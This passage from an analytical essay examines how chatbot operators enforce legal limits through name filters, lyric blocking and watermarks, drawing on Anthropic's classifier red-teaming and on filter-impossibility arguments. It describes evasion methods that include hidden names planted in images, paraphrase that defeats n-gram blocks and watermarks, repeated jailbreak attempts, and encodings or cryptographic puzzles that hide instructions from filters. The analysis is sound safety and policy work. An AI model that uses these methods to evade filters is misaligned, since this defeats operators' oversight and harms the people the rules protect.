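To keep a listed name off the screen, the software must hold back any text that could be the start of one. When the model writes "the director David", the software displays "the director" and waits for the next word. If that word is "Lynch", it releases "David Lynch". The delay is never much longer than the time the model takes to write the longest name on the list, so users would barely notice it.

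When the software finds a blocked name, it can stop the answer, replace the name or have the model try again. OpenAI chose to stop the answer, which is simple but erased all of it, including text that a fast reader may already have read.

Replacing only the name leaves the rest of the answer intact, and that text may be what causes the harm. For example, "[Name removed], the mayor of Hepburn Shire, went to prison for bribery" still identifies Hood.

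Trying again works well if the name was incidental. If a share f of the answers to a prompt contain the name, and the attempts are independent, the model needs on average

1 / (1 − f)

attempts to produce an answer without it. That is 1.05 attempts if f is 5%, but 100 if f is 99%. Almost any useful answer to "Who is Jonathan Turley?" contains the name, so at some point the software has to give up and show an error anyway.

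None of these choices fixes the mismatch between the filter and the law. Defamation law sets a semantic rule against false and damaging statements about Hood. If Ars Technica is right, OpenAI enforced a surface-level rule against his name. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, point out that filters searching for an exact name block both too much and too little. For example, ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", a film producer whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild.

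Filtering out a name may not satisfy the law either. In 2023 the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data after ChatGPT told people he was dead. According to Binns and Edwards, Hanff reported that OpenAI responded by filtering his name, and he objected that this erased nothing. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that in a later dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

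The privacy group noyb has since asked for more than a block. It filed a complaint after ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his children, and it asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it.

### Who else the filter affected

The block on "David Mayer" applied to everyone with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that ChatGPT would not acknowledge the name when one user entered it as their own.

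A theater historian named David Mayer had already suffered from this kind of matching. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias, and the professor's family told The New York Times that his travel plans were thwarted and his financial transactions frozen until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether its block was connected to him.

An operator can avoid affecting some namesakes by blocking a name only when it appears near another word, such as "Hood" near "bribery". But this would also block the true statement that Hood exposed bribery and miss the false claim that he "went to jail for corruption".

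The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt someone else's session. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint, barely legible type into an image of a math equation. When ChatGPT processed the image, it stopped, and a user who had not noticed the name would have had no idea why. Ars Technica suggests that a website owner could put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. Any filter that ends the session at a fixed string has this weakness, and the longer the list, the more strings there are to choose from. Removing only the affected sentence would do much less damage. (Users can attack filters in the other direction too, by disguising forbidden text so that it passes.)

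The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, or in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT app, and the model itself could still generate the names. An operator that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model can't assume that it gets the protections of that company's own app. It has to ask which filters apply to the API, or build its own. Someone who tested only the API would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT could print the names.

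Users also did not learn why their chats had ended. The error messages included neither a name nor a rule, and some people explained them with conspiracy theories about the Rothschild family. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that after OpenAI lifted the Mayer block, the chatbot attributed its earlier failure to "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets." This explanation was probably a guess, since a model has no information about a separate filter unless someone provides it.

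The people on the list did not get an explanation either. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that the company had never contacted him and that people in his position had little recourse. An operator could at least display "An automatic rule blocked this answer because it contains a restricted name" and offer a way to report mistakes. The message would help people evade the filter, but they could already find the restricted name by trial and error.

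### Filters that judge meaning

A filter needs a classifier to block false claims about Hood but allow true ones, or to enforce New York's ban on implying friendship. The classifier scores each reply, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to break the rule. The filter then flags every reply that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen.

A classifier works best on complete text, because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, "I am a licensed therapist" looks like a breach until the sentence continues "is something no chatbot can truthfully write". The user therefore has to wait for the whole reply, whereas a name filter holds back only a few words at a time.

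Two numbers describe the classifier's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of permitted replies that it flags. The operator also needs to know the base rate, b, which is the violation rate before filtering. The share of flagged replies that really are breaches is then

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose one reply in 10,000 breaks the rule, and the filter catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of permitted replies. Among a million replies there are 100 breaches, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted replies. Only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged replies are therefore real breaches.

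The table shows how this share changes with the base rate and the false positive rate. Sensitivity is 99% throughout, and the numbers are per million replies.

| Breaches before filtering | False positive rate | Breaches caught | Permitted replies flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
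| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

With 10,000 breaches per million, half of the flags are correct. If the developer then trains the model until only 100 breaches per million remain, 99% of the same classifier's flags are wrong. The classifier is as accurate as before, but there are far fewer breaches to find.

The filter in the example enforces the limit successfully, cutting breaches from 100 per million replies to one. But it also wrongly blocks about 101 replies for every breach it stops. If the errors were spread evenly, a user who receives 50 permitted replies in an evening would have a 39% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

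The filter's mistakes probably wouldn't be spread evenly among users. A classifier is most likely to make mistakes on permitted text that resembles a breach, so someone asking for pasta recipes may never notice the filter, while a lonely teenager may run into it constantly. If the teenager asks "Are you my friend?", the reply "I'm an AI, so I can't be your friend the way a person can" uses many of the same words as a forbidden answer. Blocking that reply would keep the teenager from reading what the law is meant to convey.

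Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more breaches through. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and sensitivity to 80%, the filter would wrongly block 1,000 replies per million instead of 9,999, but it would miss 20 breaches instead of one. A law that penalizes only breaches gives operators little reason to raise the threshold, because they lose only a little goodwill when they block a harmless reply. At New York's maximum of $25,000 per violation, blocking a flagged reply with a 1% chance of being a breach avoids up to about $250 in expected penalties, assuming the state would detect and fully punish every breach.

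Checking the flagged replies again is a better way to reduce wrongful blocking. If a second classifier were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would clear all but 100 of the 9,999 permitted replies that the first one flagged, and miss only one more breach. The real gain would be smaller because two language models are likely to misclassify some of the same sentences. Human reviewers could correct some of those shared mistakes, but users would have to wait for the review, and at 30 seconds per flagged reply it would take 84 hours of work for every million replies generated.

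The operator can also make a false positive less disruptive by having the model write another reply instead of showing an error. If the second reply passes the filter, the user waits only a few extra seconds. This will usually work for a reply about homework or a recipe, but it is less likely to work for the teenager's question, because every honest answer to it uses similar words.

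## Bans on exact text and escape by paraphrase: song lyrics

A name filter looks for a few words, but a ban on copying a song has to cover hundreds of words in a row and define how many of them a chatbot may reproduce, and how closely, before it breaks the ban. In a US copyright case, music publishers and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed on a procedure for keeping lyrics out of Claude's answers. In a German copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing certain lyrics altogether.

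### The agreement over Claude's answers

Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, and the case now covers 499 songs. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. The parties settled part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee signed on January 2, 2025.

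Under the agreement, Anthropic must keep its existing "Guardrails" against infringing output and apply consistent ones to new models. It may change them as long as the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, the procedure is as follows:

1. The publishers notify Anthropic in writing that Claude is reproducing their lyrics "in whole or in part", or creating derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones.
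2. Anthropic responds "expeditiously" and investigates, with the publishers' cooperation.
3. Anthropic replies in writing, explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating that it will not.
4. The publishers can ask the court to intervene quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement.

The agreement requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails generally effective, so one copied chorus starts the procedure but does not by itself show a breach. The agreement sets no violation rate, which leaves "materially diminish" open to argument. If a new model reproduced lyrics in 2 of every 10,000 answers to lyric requests instead of 1, Anthropic could say that the guardrails' success rate had barely changed, from 99.99% to 99.98%, while the publishers could say that infringement had doubled.

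The publishers have to notice failures themselves, although they see only their own conversations with Claude. Kaplan (2024), Anthropic's chief science officer, estimated in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* that Claude has roughly millions of conversations a day. He also said that accounts apparently linked to the publishers had repeatedly prompted for the songs, which did not "remotely reflect typical" use. A violation rate from those accounts would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic.

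Both sides have since tried to get better numbers. According to Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the court ordered a statistically significant sample of Claude's outputs relating to song lyrics. *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes a sample of five million records, in which the publishers were to count how many of the exchanges were their own, how many of those prompts produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. With these counts, Anthropic can separate the publishers' tests from other users' requests.

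In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that in their own tests Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when asked directly. Kaplan said in August 2024 that he knew of no infringing outputs the publishers had identified since Anthropic added guardrails during the lawsuit. Both statements could be true if Claude produced the copies before those guardrails were added. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers argue Anthropic adopted copyright guardrails only after they sued. Kaplan dates some of them earlier, citing a refusal from October 3, 2023, two weeks before the complaint.

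The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Lee declined to prohibit this for the time being, partly because the publishers wanted the order to cover a growing catalog. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* quotes her saying the scope "raises significant concerns regarding enforceability and manageability". Kaplan had objected that the publishers claimed millions of works, that their list was "constantly being updated", and that they had refused to provide the exact lyrics. An output filter has the same difficulty, because it cannot search for text it hasn't been given. But an operator can add a song to a filter in minutes, while removing one from a trained model requires retraining it.

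Guardrails can also create legal risk for the company that runs them. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time its guardrails detected a request for their lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reported in October 2025 that Lee found these allegations, if true, meant Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement" by users. An operator that records breaches to fix them may therefore be collecting evidence against itself. How much this matters is untested, because in April 2026 the publishers dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

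Anthropic now argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that training on the lyrics is fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. Lee heard arguments on October 21, 2026 but did not rule. At a later hearing she complained that she could not get a clear answer about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In the publishers' separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed their claims but let them amend the complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported.

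### The Munich judgment

GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA claimed that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich court largely agreed.

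The Munich court's order goes further than the American agreement because it bans the copying itself, rather than only requiring safeguards against it, and covers the model as well as its answers. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court counted both memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user as reproduction. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, OpenAI must not reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. The summary names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the models containing them.

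A perfect output filter would therefore satisfy only half of the order, because it would keep the lyrics from users but leave them in the weights. Kaplan said that a model can't "forget" what it learned from a particular text without retraining. If the judgment stands, OpenAI would have to retrain, obtain a license or perhaps run the models outside Germany.

The court also rejected the argument that users are responsible for what they ask for. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that it did so because the prompts were simple and because OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and operated them. The court might rule differently if a user had spent hours tricking the model.

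Under German civil procedure, GEMA would report a breach of the Munich order to the court, which can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each violation if the company was at fault. OpenAI might therefore avoid a fine for a rare slip that it took every reasonable step to prevent. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose which data it trained on and how much revenue the model earned.

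The judgment is not yet final, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Meanwhile, the lower court has taken the same view of memorization in a case against Suno, which generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also contains a song in a compressed and slightly inexact form.

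### How to block a copied passage

An operator that has the protected text can block exact copies of it without judging its meaning. The software first indexes every run of n consecutive words in the text. These runs overlap, so a text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. While the model writes, the software checks the last n − 1 words and removes any next word that would complete an indexed run, just as it removes other forbidden tokens.

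The invented line "My lantern hums beside the river's frozen door" has eight words. With n = 5, the index contains four runs from it, starting with "my lantern hums beside the". The model can write "My lantern hums beside", but the software then blocks "the".

The choice of n determines which text the index blocks. For each n, the table shows a harmless phrase that the index would block and the closest version of the line that it would permit.

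| n | Runs in the index | Harmless text it blocks | Closest permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | "a chair **beside the** window" | My candle hums near the water's frozen gate |
| 3 | 6 | "a path **beside the river's** edge" | My lantern sings beside the water's frozen door |
| 5 | 4 | Almost none | My lantern hums beside a river's frozen door |
| 9 | 0 | None | The whole line, unchanged |

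At n = 2, the software would constantly interfere with ordinary English. At n = 9, the model can recite the line in full, and the software intervenes only if the model continues the song. At n = 5, changing "the" to "a" is enough to evade the ban, because "the" is the fifth word and every run of five words in this line includes it.

In general, a copy escapes the block if it changes every nth word. It can keep a share of about

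1 − 1/n

of the original, which is 80% at n = 5 and 90% at n = 10. A 300-word song could come out with only 30 words changed, and no run of ten words would match.

For one song, n = 5 looks like a good compromise, but it works less well for a catalog of a million songs. If each song has 300 words, the index contains up to 296 million runs of five words. Many of these will be everyday phrases, such as "I don't want to go". The operator then has to either raise n, which lets closer copies through, or make exceptions for common phrases.

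The whole catalog can be stored in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a run it contains but occasionally reports one it doesn't. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, the filter needs about 29 bits per run, or roughly one gigabyte in total, so storage is not the obstacle. False alarms would affect about one 300-word answer in 3,400, far fewer answers than the everyday phrases would affect.

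### Near-copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built an efficient block that stopped every verbatim copy of the training data. The model still produced memorized text when prompts were slightly modified to ask for a different style, and sometimes even when they were unchanged. They concluded that exact matching is too narrow a definition of memorization.

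The lantern line suggests why even an unmodified prompt can work. The block removes one word but leaves the memorized song in the weights. After the model is forced to write "a" instead of "the", the most likely next word may still be "river's", because most of the preceding text still matches the song. The model can then return to the original until the next block, without any intent to evade it.

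Normalizing the text, as a name filter does, handles stylistic changes such as putting the song in capitals, but not a request to replace every "my" with "our", which changes the words themselves. The operator would have to anticipate each such change.

Later work has therefore measured near-verbatim copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get commercial models to continue well-known books, and counted long passages that matched almost word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing to continue.

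These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also measured what a persistent person can extract from a famous book, which is much more than a typical user would see. But it shows that the safeguards on some widely used products did not stop long near-copies, and that results varied enormously between products.

An output filter can look for near-copies by measuring the edit distance d, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. For a protected passage of L words, the share changed is d / L. "My lantern hums beside a river's frozen door" needs one edit, so its share is 12.5%. The permitted versions at n = 3 and n = 2 need two and four edits, or 25% and 50%.

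A filter that flags anything below 30% would catch the first two and miss the third. It would also flag a parody that keeps most of a verse and changes the joke, which the law may allow. Because the filter compares whole passages, the operator must delay the text longer than a block on single words would require. Within its threshold, the filter gives the same kind of guarantee as an exact block, but someone has to choose that threshold, and neither the American agreement nor any available account of the Munich order specifies one.

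### When rewording is harmless

In copyright, paraphrase is often the intended result, because the law protects the way a writer expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for others to use. A chatbot is generally allowed to say that the lantern song is about someone alone on a winter night. For example, Kaplan reports that when a user asked Claude for the lyrics to "Chasing After You", it declined to give them in full "due to copyright restrictions" and offered a short summary.

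Under New York's companion law, the same kind of rewording would defeat the rule's purpose, because "Nobody knows you the way I do" keeps the forbidden implication of "I'm your best friend". Whether paraphrase counts as evasion therefore depends on what the rule protects. A filter that makes the model paraphrase mostly achieves the purpose of a rule protecting a particular text, but if the rule protects people from a belief or an attachment, the filter may only change how the model produces it.

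Under copyright, however, avoiding the exact words is not always harmless. A German version of the invented line, "Meine Laterne summt neben der gefrorenen Tür des Flusses", shares no words with the English, so a word index would not connect the two. But a translation is a derivative work and usually needs permission. The agreement between Anthropic and the publishers also covers derivative works, so it contains a semantic rule as well as a ban on copying.

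Courts have not yet settled how to treat outputs that fall between a summary and a copy. In their motion, the publishers object to "mashups and mangled copies of lyrics" and call them unlicensed remixes. Lee suggested in October that mash-up lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The Munich court found that the lyrics' original elements stayed recognizable in ChatGPT's output. It dismissed GEMA's further claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights.

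Word-by-word blocking tends to produce this disputed kind of text. It can turn an accurate copy of a song into one with every tenth word wrong, which still looks like copying, and the songwriter may also dislike the changes. An operator that detects a copied passage would usually do better to stop the output and have the model write a summary than to let it continue past each blocked word.

Refusing to reproduce lyrics also creates false positives. A songwriter who pastes in her own verse and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling needs it to repeat nearly all of the verse. The same words would infringe copyright if they were repeated without permission. Word indexes and edit distances can't detect permission, so the operator has to account for it separately, for example by allowing the chatbot to repeat text that the user supplied. That exception would also let users paste in lyrics they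 don't own, but they would get back only what they already had.

### Marks that rewording removes

Rewording can also remove a mark that the law requires a text to carry. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

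The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. The article does not prescribe a technique. A label in a file's metadata would be enough for many images, but it is lost as soon as someone copies the text of an answer into an email. A **watermark** avoids this by putting the mark in the choice of words.

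In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then raises the scores of the green ones slightly before drawing the next token. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, the strength of the evidence in a text of T tokens, of which G are green, is

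z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text has a z near 0. If the watermark makes 75% of tokens green, a text of 200 tokens contains 150 green ones instead of the expected 100, and its z is 7.1. A detector that flags text with a z of at least 4 easily detects this watermarked text and wrongly flags about one ordinary text in 30,000.

Suppose someone rewords the text, replacing 45% of the tokens. Whether a token is green also depends on the token before it, so the mark survives only where both are unchanged, which is about 30% of the text (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The expected number of green tokens falls to 115 and z to 2.1, so the detector misses the text.

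A longer text can make up for the loss. At the same rate of rewording, z reaches 4 at about 710 tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure from an experiment. After people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, detection took 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrases tended to keep fragments of the original, and the watermark survived in those.

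This is encouraging for essays but much less so for chat. In the example above, even an unaltered reply must be 64 tokens long to reach z = 4, so a typical one-sentence answer from a companion chatbot would go undetected. A rewritten paragraph would usually go undetected too. Answers with only one correct wording also leave little room for a watermark.

A provider can guarantee that its software applies the watermark to every answer, because this is a step in a program, but not that a detector will find the mark after a user has edited the answer. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" seem to allow for this. They also mean that the requirement could become stricter as watermarks improve, without any change to the law's text.

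## Users who set out to break the rule

Most of the breaches so far were accidents. A user who wants the forbidden output can try again after every refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a model that refuses one request tends to refuse similar ones, or higher, because people learn from refusals and change their approach. Developers therefore add classifiers around the model, and Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of these.

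### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and what is forbidden. Claude may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of both kinds, software translates and rewords them, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message. The other checks the answer as Claude generates it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

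An operator could use the same method for a legal rule about meaning by writing the statute's categories into the list.

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to test a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a **universal jailbreak**, a reusable method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. The testers had ten such questions and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got even half of an unguarded model's detail on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

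Anthropic then trained a more permissive version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests using attacks left out of its training, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%. This version is much more practical than the prototype, but the human testers had attacked the prototype, so their failure to break it is only weak evidence that this version is secure.

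*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people later broke the two-classifier design with four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average. One weakness was that the output classifier judged the answer by itself, and some answers look harmless without the question. The newer versions check the question and answer together. To save money, the final version first screens everything with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal state, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on for a full check.

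The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
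| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then full check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then full check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The small counts of serious weaknesses weaken the evidence that it is safer than the first version. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the final version uses less computation is much stronger. Testers in the bounty program also found no universal jailbreak in the third version, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

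Software errors can also defeat a good classifier. One report in the 2025 test looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that its system was letting through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That may be too little text to help anyone build a weapon, but it is more than enough to contain a banned word.

### How much effort an attack takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. AISI attributes such gains mostly to the money and work that companies put into safeguards. Across the models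 in a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

Later tests had similar results. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same test, says breaking through took about six hours.

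*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It estimated the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and at under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and a skilled attacker could do better than its toolkit.

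Most users won't spend seven hours or $14,000 to make a chatbot break a rule, but only one has to find a method and publish it for others to use. AISI's 10-minute success used an attack that was already public, and FAR.AI found components of some of its successful attacks on forums and in code repositories. An operator therefore has to keep testing after release and fix the weaknesses it finds.

None of this protects an open-weight model. Users who run their own copy can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't patch that copy. There is also no operator for a law to place the duty on.

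### Why weapons are the easy case

Limits on everyday wording are harder to enforce than limits on weapons information. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological weapons requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in safeguards for that one narrow subject.

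Investment is probably not the whole reason, since AISI notes that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful answers. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a developer can filter such questions strictly and inconvenience few people. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

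Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted replies that touch on its subject, and nothing else. If 5% of an assistant's replies touch on chemistry, a chemical weapons filter blocks 0.05% of permitted replies. On a companion app where 60% of replies touch on feelings or friendship, a filter for implied affection with the same error rate blocks 0.6%, twelve times as many.

An attacker also needs far less text from the model to break a rule about wording. Building a weapon requires many detailed and correct answers, which give a classifier many chances to detect the attempt, while a user who wants a chatbot to write "I am human" needs it to produce those three words only once. The hours and dollars above all refer to universal jailbreaks, which Davies distinguishes from cases where a model says something toxic once. An operator enforcing a semantic rule on wording should expect users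 to get past its filter with much less effort.

### Why no filter catches every encoding

Better classifiers make attacks harder, but in *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter for meaning can be perfect. For example, two friends can agree that "It is raining" means "I love you". To stop them from sending that message, a filter would also have to block "It is raining", and the friends could have chosen any other sentence instead.

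The formal version has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it is also forbidden, provided that the user can decode it.
2. The model can apply any encoding that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which encodings the user can decode.

Suppose the filter permits some text a and forbids some text b. Some reversible encoding turns b into a. The model may have used that encoding, and the user may be able to undo it, so by the first premise a is also forbidden, which contradicts the assumption. The filter must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

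The theorem depends mostly on its first premise, which the proof applies very strictly, treating a text as forbidden if the user *might* be able to decode it. No court would ban "It is raining" on that basis. The theorem rules out a perfect filter but gives no reason to think that a good one will fail often.

The third premise is false for a classifier that reads the whole conversation, because the user normally has to explain the code there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such systems. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can decide what every possible program will do, but they concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory.

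The second premise was weaker in 2023 than it is now, though encoding still reduces accuracy. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised hard science questions and their answers in two ways that attackers had used, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This loss matters to someone who needs correct instructions for a weapon, but it hardly protects a rule against declarations of love, which a model can encode without solving anything difficult.

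Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related result with cryptography. They hide a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt, behind a puzzle that is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard example is to calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p × q for two secret primes

Without knowing the primes, a computer is believed to need t squarings, one after another. Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut. With r = 2, p = 5, q = 11 and t = 1,000,000, the primes reduce the exponent to 16, so four squarings replace a million. (Real puzzles use enormous primes, since anyone can factor 55.)

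If the model runs long enough to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, the filter can't distinguish the harmful prompt from an ordinary one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that the filter must let a wide variety of ordinary prompts through. It also requires a model built to find and obey the hidden instruction. The theorem therefore shows that some possible model defeats every such filter, but it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT does.

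A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can efficiently recognize in the text. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, as with a banned string.

| Premise | Rule about meaning | Pure string rule |
|---|---|---|
| An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden | Plausible if the user can decode it | False, because its characters are different |
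| The model can apply any encoding | Increasingly true | True, but the encoded text breaks no rule |
| The filter sees only the output | False if it reads the whole conversation | True, but it needs nothing else |
| The filter is much faster than the model | Usually true, to save money | True, but a text search is fast enough |
| Nobody can efficiently recognize a forbidden output | Doubtful, since a court must be able to | False, because a search finds every one |

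The guarantee that blocking gives for a pure string rule still holds, because each argument depends on a premise that is false for such a rule.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and control who has access to what. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and only Fable is available for general use. The age check in New York's January print would also have controlled access, though a determined teenager might have found it easier to get around than the chatbot's restrictions.

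### Does an extracted sentence count?

A law might ban chatbots from claiming to be human. If an adult who knows a chatbot is software spends an evening getting it to write "I am human" and then posts a screenshot, has the operator broken that law?

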